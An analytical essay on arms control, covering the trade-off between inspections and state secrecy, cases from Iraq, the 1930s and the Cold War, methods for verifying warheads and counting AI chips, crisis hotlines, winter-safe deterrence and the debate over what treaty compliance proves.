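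Coe and Vaynman consider the risk that inspections will expose a state's secrets the main obstacle to arms control. They argue that the fear of cheating explains little by itself, because a state could dispel that fear by letting its rival inspect it.

### The least and the most that inspectors may see

In the model, state A wants to prevent state B from arming. In each period, A either offers B terms or takes a costly action, such as attacking or building more weapons of its own. B decides whether to admit monitors and whether to start arming in secret, which may take several attempts. Let τ be the chance that A notices an attempt that has not yet succeeded. If B refuses monitors, A has only its own spies and satellites, and the chance is τ_c. If B admits them, τ rises, but A may also learn things that would help it in a war.

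For an agreement to work, monitoring must catch cheating often enough that B would rather comply, which sets a minimum, τ_min. It must also reveal so little else that A would rather keep the agreement than exploit what it has seen, which sets a maximum, τ_max.

A simplified example shows where the two limits come from. Suppose B gains 30 if it arms unnoticed and loses 20 if A catches it. On average, cheating is worth

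30(1 − τ) − 20τ = 30 − 50τ,

so it doesn't pay if τ is at least 60%. Suppose also that keeping the agreement is worth 70 to A, and that turning on B is worth 50 plus the value of the secrets A has learned. If the secrets are worth 25τ, A will keep the agreement as long as τ is no higher than 80%. If inspections reveal more and the secrets are worth 40τ, the maximum falls to 50%.

| A's own intelligence (τ_c) | τ_min | τ_max | Condition | Result |
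|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60% | 80% | τ_c ≥ τ_min | Agreement without inspections |
| 30% | 60% | 80% | τ_c < τ_min ≤ τ_max | Agreement with inspections that raise τ to between 60% and 80% |
| 30% | 60% | 50% | τ_c < τ_min and τ_max < τ_min | No agreement |

In the full model, where the game repeats, B resists the temptation to cheat in secret if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

Here λ is the chance that one period of secret arming succeeds, k is the cost of that arming, and G is how much better off B is with the new weapons than if A punishes B. S is what the agreement saves the two sides together, and δ is the discount factor. The left side is the reward B stands to lose, multiplied by the chance that A finds out, either because the weapons appear or because monitors catch a failed attempt. The right side is B's expected gain.

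The minimum therefore rises if B can arm quickly or if the weapons would matter a lot. In the simplified example, τ_min would be 90% if secret arming were worth 180 to B instead of 30. Coe and Vaynman infer that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because breakout is most dangerous at zero.

If inspectors could learn only whether B was arming, then according to the model an agreement would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. This holds even if B could arm in a week and A would need a year to respond. B could offer enough access for A to notice any cheating at once. If B did cheat, A would be no worse off than without an agreement, since B would have armed anyway. Until B cheated, both would save the cost of arming.

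This result depends on the generous assumptions that inspectors can in principle see everything and that their work costs almost nothing. More importantly, it assumes that B has not yet built the weapons, so the agreement does not change the balance of power. A treaty that requires a state to scrap missiles it already has can weaken that state even if monitoring is perfect, so the result applies better to freezes than to disarmament. In Coe and Vaynman's extension, where both sides can arm, the trade-off prevents an agreement if it is too severe for either side.

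The risk of exposing secrets depends on what inspectors have to visit and what else is there. A ban on making nuclear explosive material requires visits to a few large plants. A ban on turning that material into bombs might require searches of many military bases, because the work is small-scale, quick and easy to pass off as ordinary explosives testing. Secretive governments also have more to lose from a visit than governments whose newspapers already report on the army and the economy.

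### Iraq, the 1930s and the Cold War

After the Gulf War of 1991, the United Nations sent inspectors to Iraq to end its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes. Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear work from American intelligence before the war. It also hid most of its biological weapons programme for years afterwards, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected over a family dispute. Because Iraqi weapons work was so hard to detect, only very intrusive inspections could have reassured Washington.

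Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but it continued to obstruct inspectors. Almost all the obstruction was at sites important to Saddam's safety, such as his palaces and the facilities of the Special Security Office, which protected him as well as hiding weapons work. The United States was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him, and the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to co-ordinate with people plotting a coup. On captured tapes, Saddam and senior officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Many American officials took the obstruction as proof of hidden weapons.

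Coe and Vaynman go too far in concluding that without the trade-off Iraq would have accepted full inspections and there would have been no war in 2003. Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, and the United States wanted to be rid of Saddam as well as his weapons, so full inspections might not have satisfied Washington. They also cite the American-led team that searched Iraq after the invasion as evidence that thorough inspection was possible, but that team worked in an occupied country.

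Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which they could watch without inspectors, but failed to limit armies and air forces. A factory that made airliners could soon make bombers, and a country with conscription could expand its army quickly, so France insisted on inspections. The Allies already knew that inspections could work, because they had supervised Germany's disarmament closely after 1919.

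Britain refused, mainly because it feared that inspectors would see how weak it was. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which was acceptable only while other countries didn't know. The First Lord of the Admiralty called this the "bareness of the cupboard". If the French had seen it, they might have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend them against Germany. The American navy also worried about what Japan might learn of its defences in the Philippines.

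The British documents are strong evidence that officials thought about the trade-off between checking compliance and protecting secrets. They don't show that inspections were the last obstacle to an agreement, since France and Germany also disagreed about whether Germany could have equal forces, and Hitler withdrew Germany from the disarmament conference in October 1933.

In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles with extensive inspections. The Soviet Union rejected it, and American officials privately doubted that they could accept such inspections either. In 1972 the two countries agreed on SALT I, which relied on each state's own satellites, sensors and intelligence ("national technical means") for verification. American satellites could count silos and submarines but not the missiles themselves, so the negotiators limited launchers. Coe and Vaynman attribute the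 later success to better satellites, although they acknowledge that a freeze in 1964 would also have left the Soviet Union with fewer missiles than the United States.

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, put more weight on a change in the missiles. In the early 1960s American satellites could already see the main Soviet launch sites, but the space programme and the missile force used the same rockets and launch pads. By about 1970 military missiles were in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and used separate, well-known sites. They argue that a treaty became easier partly because the two kinds of rocket no longer looked alike.

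The other pair is the two rounds of talks on intermediate-range missiles. In the first, from 1980 to 1983, the United States demanded inspections of any missile-related site at any time. Its officials later realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right in America, where they could learn about stealth aircraft and radar. Critics in Washington objected that the inspectors might even get into a Kellogg's cereal factory. The CIA recommended dropping inspections altogether.

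Inspectors counted missiles at the gate of a Soviet factory that made both the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25. The two looked alike from outside and had the same first stage, so American engineers designed an X-ray scanner that measured the second stage, where they differed, without anyone opening the canister. The scanner revealed little else about the SS-25, but Soviet officials still watched it closely and later complained that its images covered several centimetres more than the rules allowed. Away from the factory, inspectors used a separate neutron detector, which *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes as a way to tell the two missiles apart by their warheads.

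Soviet leaders also changed their minds about what they had to hide. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the head of the general staff objected that inspections of forces in Europe would expose the disorder in Soviet divisions. The politicians overruled him because they thought exposing the disorder would embarrass the army without weakening the country. By 1987 the Soviet Union was offering to let inspectors inside its missile factories, which was more than the United States wanted.

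Coe and Vaynman treat this new view of the risks as the reason a treaty became possible. But the leaders who judged inspections harmless also wanted a treaty, and people who want an agreement tend to play down its dangers. The scanner is better evidence for the theory because it reduced what inspectors could learn, regardless of what anyone in Moscow wanted.

The arms races in these three settings, where Coe and Vaynman found the trade-off, account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, after adjustment for inflation. This is not an estimate of how much arming the trade-off caused, because some of the money paid for forces that no government had thought of limiting. Coe and Vaynman also chose the settings for their variety, so we can't infer from the figure how common the trade-off is elsewhere, but it has arisen in some of the largest arms races in history.

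### Weapons that resemble civilian goods

Aircraft and rockets were hard to limit when military and civilian versions looked alike. Vaynman and Volpe graded 24 kinds of weapon and weapon platform on how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and on how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell military from civilian | Long-range missiles since about 1970: few obstacles to agreement | Warships, aircraft, tanks: agreements that rely on intelligence or restrict inspectors |
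| Hard to tell military from civilian | Nuclear material: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites since about 1970: almost no agreements |

A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so only inspectors can tell which it is doing. Governments could accept inspections because inspecting a nuclear plant reveals very little about tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use international inspectors to steal industrial secrets, but they mentioned no danger to their armed forces. They also thought inspections would help convince Moscow that West Germany wasn't building a bomb.

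Vaynman and Volpe say a technology is in a "dead zone" when it has many uses and poor visibility. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. When the superpowers discussed banning anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979, the Soviet Union wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, which the United States considered civilian. Those talks failed, as did two later attempts. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections thorough enough to settle such questions could put American secrets at unacceptable risk.

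Vaynman and Volpe followed a written codebook, but they knew which treaties had succeeded when they graded the technologies. Weapons with many uses are also the ones that armed forces most want to keep, so some governments might have refused to limit drones or cyber weapons even if checking compliance had been easy.

States can escape the dead zone by giving up the civilian use as well. Coe and Vaynman point out that the powers of the 1930s could have banned the manufacture of all motor vehicles, which would have made it easy to catch anyone building tanks, but the ban would have done enormous damage to their economies.

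### Checking a warhead without looking inside

Future nuclear treaties may have to limit warheads in storage, which satellites can't count. Inspectors would have to confirm that an object in a container was a real warhead, although its design is one of its owner's most closely guarded secrets.

The simplest protection is managed access, in which the host covers sensitive equipment or restricts where inspectors may go. Under New START, inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads, but the host could cover each warhead first. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, inspectors routinely monitored Iran's reactors and centrifuge plants, but not the military bases where it had reportedly tested explosives, since visits there could have helped the United States choose targets. Such restrictions leave uncertainty about whatever the inspectors don't see.

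States can also have an international body check compliance and report only whether they comply. This helps if both sides trust the body, but the CIA's use of the inspections in Iraq for spying gave other governments a reason to distrust such bodies.

An information barrier is a sealed computer that lets an inspector check a container for a warhead without seeing the measurements. It compares the radiation from the container with what a warhead should emit, and shows only a green or red light. American, Russian and international experts worked on such devices from 1996 to 2002, and Britain and Norway later built one together. Both sides have to trust the device, but the inspected state fears that it secretly stores the readings, and the inspector fears that the state has rigged it to show green.

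In 2014 the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a method that avoids recording the secret. It is a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The inspector chooses a reference warhead, for example from a missile picked at random at a base. A beam of neutrons passes through the warhead to a bank of detectors. Different parts block different numbers of neutrons, so the counts would normally form a picture of the inside.

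To hide that picture, the owner secretly loads each detector beforehand with enough counts that a real warhead will bring it to the same total, say 1,000. If a real warhead lets 300 neutrons through at one point and 600 at another, the owner loads those detectors with 700 and 400. After the exposure both show about 1,000, and the inspector sees a blank image. If someone has removed part of the warhead, more neutrons get through there, and that detector's total is too high.

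The owner might try to cheat by preparing the detectors to suit a fake. To prevent this, the owner prepares two sets, and the inspector decides at random which one goes behind the reference warhead and which behind the object under test. If one set suits only a fake, it will end up behind the real warhead half the time and produce an obvious pattern. The chance of catching the owner in n rounds is

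1 − (1/2)ⁿ,

or about 97% after five rounds.

In 2016 a team that included Glaser and Goldston reported a successful test on arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology later tested a related method, which uses high-energy photons, on mock warhead parts. Neither test used a real warhead, and no treaty has adopted either method. A genuine warhead placed slightly out of position could spoil the blank image and reveal part of its design. Even if engineers solve these problems, these methods can only check objects that a state presents for inspection, so they can't find hidden bombs, which are people's main worry about abolition.

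### Counting AI chips

Vaynman and Volpe expected artificial intelligence to fall into the dead zone, because the difference between a military system and a civilian one may be hidden in the code, and because armies and companies would use the technology for almost everything. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, they propose that inspectors concentrate on the specialised chips that train and run large AI models. Nobody can tell what a chip is for by looking at it, but chips, unlike software, are physical objects that inspectors can count.

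Few companies can make the most advanced chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that one Taiwanese firm, TSMC, makes almost all of them, three firms supply their high-speed memory, and one Dutch firm, ASML, builds the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at these firms' plants could follow each new chip to a registered data centre.

Verification could begin with methods that already exist. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes inspectors who visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as ready for use, though it takes a lot of labour and doesn't provide continuous monitoring.

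A chip could also report its location by answering a signal from a server at a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 km away. Inspectors would learn roughly where it was without entering the building. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes this method as novel but not invasive, unlike on-site inspection, which it classes as established but invasive. The method fails if someone extracts the secret key the chip uses to sign its reply, so it probably needs more secure chips than those now in use.

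Existing chips are harder to track than new ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. From public sources, Epoch AI could name the companies that own 15.7 million of them, but it had identified the buildings that house only 15%. It was looking only for large sites, and governments with spies and customs records could do better. Still, at least hundreds of thousands of chips have no known owner.

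Koopmanschap and Barten divide the task into keeping monitored chips within the rules, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. They expect monitoring and tracking to keep working even if a dangerous project needs fewer chips than it does today. Finding hidden chips gets harder as that number falls, because a small data centre looks like many other buildings and has few employees who might reveal it.

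### Checking what the chips do

Counting chips reveals little more than how many a state has. Checking how it uses them could expose military plans, company secrets and the weights of its AI models, which are the numbers that store what a model has learned. The trade-off between checking compliance and protecting secrets could be more severe for AI than it was for missiles, because someone who copies a model's weights has the model, while a visitor to a missile factory can't carry away a missile.

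One proposed solution is to account for most of a data centre's computing time. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. Suppose its operator declares how they were used and inspectors confirm 7 million of them. If a forbidden training run needs 1 million chip-hours, the remaining 200,000 are too few for one, so the inspectors don't have to know what they were used for.

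To confirm the declared work, inspectors would repeat randomly chosen parts of it and compare the results. They would have to do this in a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak, which Scher and Thiergart consider difficult to arrange. A simpler method limits the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips could exchange data quickly with each other, but their link to the outside would be wide enough only for sending text to users, not for a large training run. Inspectors would check the cables without having to read any code.

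Other proposals build the checks into the hardware. A small security processor beside each AI chip would record or restrict what the chip does, inside a case that disables it if anyone tampers with it. American officials would hardly trust such a processor if China had designed it, and Chinese officials would be just as suspicious of an American one. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a series on these devices, suggest using two processors, one from each bloc, and locking the chip if their outputs differ. They also propose extensive tests on a small random sample of finished devices, such as one in every thousand. If someone had slipped in 1,000 altered devices, the chance that the sample included at least one would be

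1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

No single check has to be perfect if a state can combine several. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers: security features in the chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, programmes for whistle-blowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. If each layer independently had a 50% chance of catching a violation, together they would catch about 98% of violations. In a country where employees are afraid to talk, the three layers that depend on people might have only a 10% chance each, and the total would drop to about 91%. It would drop further if one flaw defeated several technical layers.

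The methods are at very different stages of development.

| Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts, cameras and site visits | Usable now | Undeclared chips |
| Whistle-blowers and interviews | Usable now, with uncertain results | Loyal or frightened staff |
| Narrow links between groups of chips | Minor changes to existing technology | Training methods that need less communication |
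| Location by signal delay | Needs more secure chips | Stolen keys |
| Repeating declared work | Needs a data centre that both sides trust | Disguised code or data |
| Security processors beside the chips | Perhaps two years for a first version, longer for one rivals would trust | Hidden flaws in design or manufacture |

Baker and colleagues warn that states could probably get around the technical layers of verification until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart say that most of the methods they survey need years of research, although physical access can often substitute for missing technology. Relying on physical access worsens the trade-off between verification and secrecy, because states would have to admit more inspectors until better tools were available.

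Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. They are much less hopeful about AI in weapons, where states would have to open drones and missiles to inspection, and they expect verification to be limited even after five years. Fujimoto and Benz add that a neutron count can identify a missile, but no physical measurement can yet show whether an AI system is dangerous.

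### When dangerous systems need fewer chips

Better algorithms can reduce the computing needed to train the same model. In the bookkeeping example, the 200,000 unexplained chip-hours were too few for a forbidden run, which needed 1 million. If new algorithms cut the requirement to 100,000, the same gap would be enough for two runs, even though the inspectors had done their work as well as before.

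Distributed training, which spreads one training run over many data centres, causes a similar problem. If ten data centres each have 200,000 unexplained chip-hours, the total is 2 million, and inspectors who cleared each site separately could miss a forbidden run. They would have to add up the unexplained chip-hours across a whole country and monitor much smaller sites.

Harack and colleagues assume in their five-year estimate that algorithms improve quickly and that distributed training works well. But no method can check a small data centre until someone finds it, and Koopmanschap and Barten think enforcement will fail first at this step. A treaty might slow the problem by restricting research on better algorithms. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers checks on such research, but concludes that monitoring known chips cannot rule it out in secret data centres.

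States could also switch the chips off. Inspectors can confirm that a building draws no power without learning anything about the software, and Koopmanschap and Barten regard a complete shutdown as the most reliable fallback for monitored sites. A shutdown is easy to check because it stops civilian uses too, but the loss of those uses limits how widely states could apply a pause in AI development.

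Better tools would let states reveal less, and governments can start building them without a treaty. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make rules on AI credible without requiring states or companies to reveal their secrets. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes testing some of them first on American export controls, which already depend on knowing where chips go. In late 1983, just after the first round of talks on intermediate-range missiles had collapsed, the Pentagon asked for ways to monitor missile factory gates. A national laboratory had built a full-scale demonstration site before inspections began under the eventual treaty.

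## Do measures that ask little of states reduce the danger?

States that will not open their missile factories to a rival's inspectors may still agree to risk-reduction measures, such as hotlines and launch notifications. These measures lower the chance of war by accident or misreading without cutting forces, and they need few inspectors or none. They fit a classic definition of arms control that Perkovich quotes, which covers any military co-operation between potential enemies that makes war less likely, less violent or less expensive to prepare for.

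| Measure | Failure it addresses | What it asks of states |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline (1963) | Slow or confusing messages in a crisis | Equipment, and a willingness to answer |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement (1972) | Collisions and mock attacks between warships | Some freedom to harass rival ships |
| Launch notification | A missile test that looks like an attack | Advance notice of some launches |
| Taking weapons off high alert | A launch in response to a false alarm | The ability to fire within minutes |
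| No-first-use pledge | Fear of a nuclear first strike, which tempts the other side to fire early | The threat to use nuclear weapons first |
| US-China statement on human control (2024) | A computer error that nobody corrects | Any plan to automate the decision to fire |

### Slow messages, collisions and false alarms

During the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, messages between John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev sometimes took many hours to arrive. At one point Kennedy's advisers had to guess what Moscow wanted from two contradictory letters by Khrushchev. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) describes how quickly the two governments dealt with the problem. The United States proposed a direct link that December, the Soviet Union accepted in April, and the link was working by the end of August 1963. According to Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*, it connected two sets of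 teletype machines, not telephones, by a cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup.

The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged 20 hotline messages during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. Lyndon Johnson used the line to assure the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the United States also wanted a ceasefire. On 10 June Kosygin complained that Israel was still attacking Syria and threatened military action that might lead to "a grave catastrophe". Johnson responded by sending the US Sixth Fleet towards the Syrian coast. The crisis then eased, partly because Israel had finished capturing the Golan Heights. Miller concludes that the hotline made the crisis worse on 10 June. But Johnson learned at once how close the Soviet Union was to intervening, which he might otherwise have had to infer from its troop movements.

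Other leaders have used the hotline to apply pressure, as Henry Kissinger did during the India-Pakistan war of 1971. Thomas Schelling had hoped that leaders could use such a link to limit or stop a war, but a Harvard group warned in 1983 that the hotline might not survive anything larger than a very small nuclear exchange.

The danger at sea came from how captains handled their ships. In May 1967 an American destroyer and Soviet warships collided twice in two days in the Sea of Japan. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 required captains to keep clear of each other's formations, to signal dangerous manoeuvres, and not to simulate attacks by pointing guns or missile launchers at each other's ships. The two navies met every year to review complaints. Serious incidents became rarer, partly because of the agreement and partly because relations were improving anyway. The agreement could not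 stop a government that wanted a collision. In February 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships that had entered waters in the Black Sea claimed by the Soviet Union.

Under a 1988 agreement, the United States and Russia give each other at least a day's notice of long-range ballistic missile launches. China and Russia have a similar agreement, but China and the United States have none. In *Revamping Nuclear Arms Control*, Acton, MacDonald and Vaddi (2020) propose that all three countries notify one another of launches, including launches of missiles that glide to their targets, which no agreement covers. They warn that even preparations for a test could look like preparations for an attack and tempt a rival to strike first. They think advance notice would add little to what foreign spies can already see of a test, though some officials may worry that it would help those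 spies.

Advance notice of a launch helps only if it reaches the right people. In January 1995 Norway told Russia that it would launch a research rocket, but the message never reached the Russian radar crews. Their alarm reached Boris Yeltsin, whose aides brought him the briefcase for ordering a nuclear attack. The United States and Russia have risk reduction centres that work round the clock to pass on such messages. On 11 September 2001 American officials used theirs to reassure the Kremlin that American forces were not preparing to act against Russia, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*. China has no such centre and has rejected calls for new notification agreements, but it voluntarily told the United States and other countries about missile tests into the Pacific in 2024 and 2026.

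A Russian missile could reach the United States in about half an hour. An American president who wanted to fire land-based missiles before losing them would therefore have only minutes to decide whether a warning was real. Taking weapons off high alert, for example by storing warheads away from their missiles, would extend that time to hours or days. In 1991 George H. W. Bush took American bombers and 450 older missiles off alert, and Mikhail Gorbachev did the same with about 500 Soviet missiles, but both countries kept many others ready.

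The drawback of keeping missiles off alert is that states could race to make them ready, a smaller version of the race to rearm that Schelling feared in a world without nuclear weapons. If two states each need 24 hours to make their missiles ready and one starts six hours earlier, only that state can fire for six hours. Hidden submarines reduce this advantage because the slower state can still use them to retaliate.

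Promises not to aim missiles at other states achieve much less, because crews can load new targets within minutes. In January 2022 the five recognised nuclear powers repeated that they aimed none of their weapons at each other or any other state, according to the text in Últimas Noticias' *Rusia, China, EEUU, Gran Bretaña y Francia acuerdan evitar una guerra nuclear*.

No-first-use pledges are also hard to check. China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first. The Soviet Union made the same promise in 1982, and Russia dropped it in 1993, when its conventional forces had become much weaker. A pledge is more convincing if a state's forces match it. China's has been easier to believe because it has kept most of its warheads in storage, but it will become harder to believe if China puts more of them on missiles ready to fire. The United States has never made such a pledge, partly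 because it promises to defend allies such as South Korea with nuclear weapons if necessary.

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government was known to be planning otherwise, so the agreement changed little. It also left both free to use AI in warning systems and to advise leaders. A president with six minutes to act on a computer's assessment would still make the decision, but might not have time to check the assessment.

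### Calls that nobody answered

In 2001 a Chinese fighter and an American reconnaissance plane collided over the South China Sea. George W. Bush tried and failed 12 times to reach China's president, Jiang Zemin, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum*. In March 2009 Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship, and a Pentagon adviser recalled that the telephone in Beijing "just rang". Officials spoke roughly a day later. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from the US defence secretary.

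Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023) explains why the military line has worked so badly. Under the 2008 agreement, a side that receives a request for a call has at least 48 hours to respond. Chinese generals can't speak for their government until its leaders have consulted each other. David Sedney, who negotiated the arrangement for the Pentagon, said that Chinese staff answered test calls and holiday greetings, but on sensitive matters they promised to check with their leaders and nothing happened.

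Chinese leaders also suspect that the United States wants the hotline so that it can provoke China and then use it to avoid the consequences. There is some logic to this suspicion. If a reliable hotline halved the chance that any one incident would lead to fighting, but the United States then flew three times as many patrols near China, the total danger would rise by half. There is no evidence that a hotline would lead to more patrols, but a government that dislikes the patrols has some reason to keep them risky.

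*A Crisis in Communication* (Chen 2023) argues that the two countries need some trust in each other before their hotlines can work, and that they should save the hotline for real emergencies. But the United States and the Soviet Union hardly trusted each other when they signed their hotline agreement, only eight months after the Cuban crisis had frightened them both.

If China is serious about the crisis-communication mechanisms Xi proposed at Shenzhen, it could show this by keeping an officer on duty day and night who has the authority to discuss a crisis. More test calls would be weak evidence of this, since Chinese officials already answer those.

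### Stabilise the competition, or freeze it?

Perkovich, Yoshida and Nishida (2025), in *Rethinking a Political Approach to Nuclear Abolition*, argue that preventing nuclear war requires governments to focus more on politics than on the number or quality of weapons. Their argument supports stabilising nuclear competition before trying to end it. If China and the United States ever fight a nuclear war, it will probably begin with a dispute over somewhere like Taiwan, and how they handle that dispute will matter more than whether they have a few hundred more or fewer warheads. But political restraint can also require major concessions. A promise not to change borders by force would require Russia to give up its aims in Ukraine, which it may value more than a few hundred warheads.

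Daryl Kimball proposed in Arms Control Today (December 2026) that the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain freeze the size of their nuclear forces, especially long-range missiles and bombers, and promise not to add warheads to those they already have. The five states would not have to scrap any weapons. The United States and Russia would meanwhile negotiate a successor to New START.

A freeze would nevertheless restrict China much more than it would the United States or Russia. China's arsenal roughly doubled between 2020 and 2025, according to Chatham House's *Avoiding a new nuclear arms race* (2026). If China would otherwise go from 620 warheads to 1,000, while the United States and Russia stayed at about 5,000 each, a freeze would prevent China from adding 380 warheads and its rivals from adding none. In practice it would restrain the other two a little, because they have been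 free to load more warheads onto their missiles since New START expired. Satellites could spot new silos and submarines, but they couldn't count extra warheads on an existing missile.

China would more easily accept a limit that it has no plans to reach. The European Council on Foreign Relations suggests that China, Russia and the United States could voluntarily keep to New START's limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. China would probably stay below 700 even if it loaded every launcher it has, so it would give up nothing, but the limit would still restrict Russia and the United States.

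Acton and colleagues suggest a different bargain, in which China and the United States would both stop producing material for nuclear weapons. American intelligence judged in 2020 that China didn't have enough of it to match the American arsenal, so a halt would indirectly cap China's warheads. The United States stopped production long ago and has more than it needs. Acton and colleagues accept that the bargain favours the United States, which would therefore have to offer China something else.

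### Winter-safe deterrence

In *Winter-Safe Deterrence* (2015), Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, tried to design a much larger reduction that nuclear-armed states would accept. He began with a danger they all share, nuclear winter. Smoke from burning cities would rise above the clouds, where rain can't wash it out, then spread around the world and block sunlight for years. Harvests would fail even in countries far from the war. Baum gives these estimates.

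| Weapons used | Smoke, in millions of tonnes | Fall in temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 100, each the size of the Hiroshima bomb | 5 | About 1.25°C |
| About 1,200 | 50 | About 4°C |
| About 4,000 | 150 | About 8°C |

A study Baum cites found that even the smallest of these wars, modelled as one between India and Pakistan, would put at least two billion people at risk of starvation. So a state that launched a large attack could starve its own people even if its enemy never fired back.

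Baum proposed that states keep deterrence but hold only forces that could not cause a catastrophic nuclear winter. He set the limit at about 50 Hiroshima-sized weapons for the whole world, half the number in the India-Pakistan scenario, but did not derive it from a known threshold. He chose a cautious limit because nobody knows how well societies would cope with the cold, and a permanent collapse of civilisation would also harm all future generations. He would raise the limit if research showed that larger arsenals were safe. Many of today's warheads are several times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, so a treaty would have to limit their power as well as their number.

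Baum hoped that governments would be more likely to act on a plan that respected the reasons they give for keeping nuclear weapons. But his limit of 50 weapons, shared among nine states, would leave each with five or six. The United States and Russia would have to scrap nearly 99.9% of their warheads, and a surprise attack or a few hidden bombs could then decide a war. A critic in Foreign Policy In Focus argued that 50 is so close to zero that states might as well disarm completely. Although the plan keeps deterrence in principle, it is nearly as hard to adopt as abolition because it would remove almost all the weapons that governments think deterrence requires.

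Baum suggested that states might replace the warheads they gave up with other weapons, including some that the Biological Weapons Convention bans. This caused an uproar, and the journal *Contemporary Security Policy* held a symposium with responses from Christian Enemark, Jean Pascal Zanders, Patricia Lewis and others. Critics objected to the use of banned weapons, to the uncertain science, and to giving deterrence new legitimacy.

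In *Debate Page* (2015), his account of the dispute, Baum conceded that critics had given several reasons why biological weapons were not such a promising substitute for nuclear weapons. He also agreed that the treaty banning them should survive. He was right to concede this, because a plan to prevent one catastrophe should not weaken a ban that helps prevent another. But the concession left a gap in his proposal, because without substitutes Pakistan would have to face India's larger army with only a few nuclear weapons.

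Baum's original article pointed out that two research groups using different climate models got similar results. It also cited the 1815 eruption of Mount Tambora, which cooled the world by about 0.5°C and caused food shortages. It is harder to establish how much smoke would rise high enough to cool the climate. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated the India-Pakistan case in 2018 and found that much less would do so. Baum sees such uncertainty as a reason for caution, but a government that wants to keep its weapons can use it to justify waiting.

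On legitimising deterrence, the critic in Foreign Policy In Focus thought the plan would help nuclear weapons to exist for ever, and accused Baum of neglecting the people whom blast and radiation would kill. Baum replied that states should ideally stop feeling a need to threaten each other with mass destruction, but that while they do, it is worth asking how they could make the threat less dangerous. His reply to the symposium, *Winter-safe deterrence as a practical contribution to reducing nuclear winter risk* (2015), takes the same practical approach. A war with fifty bombs could still kill millions of people, though far fewer than the billions who could die in a war with thousands.

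### Why good compliance proves little

States have kept many of their smaller promises. Some scholars of international law, including Abram and Antonia Chayes, found from such records that states generally comply with treaties even though nobody punishes them for violations, and inferred that punishment matters little.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, argue that states may comply with treaties because the treaties require little of them. They give the example of a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals by 75% has harmed her district's orchestras. She goes to concerts there and in a district that made no cuts, counts few mistakes in either, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But her orchestras may have switched to easier music. States also choose what to attempt, and they seldom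 spend years negotiating a treaty that they expect someone to break.

In the paper's model, two countries start with tariffs of 100% and consider cutting them. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the agreement. If the countries agree to cut tariffs by 5%, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to prevent cheating. Deeper cuts require the threat of longer retaliation, and even permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

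Downs and colleagues argue that much of the arms-control record consists of agreements that asked little of states. SALT I froze land-based missile launchers at the number the two sides already had or were building. SALT II would have allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70%. Compliance with such limits is very weak evidence of whether states would comply with steep cuts.

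The INF and START treaties are harder for Downs and colleagues to explain, because both required large reductions but had no formal system of punishment. They answer that the Soviet system was collapsing, so its earlier behaviour is a poor guide to what the Soviet government would have done without the treaties. That may be true of START, but the Soviet Union lasted another four years after Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty. If every deep treaty counts as shallow once a government changes its aims, no evidence could refute their theory.

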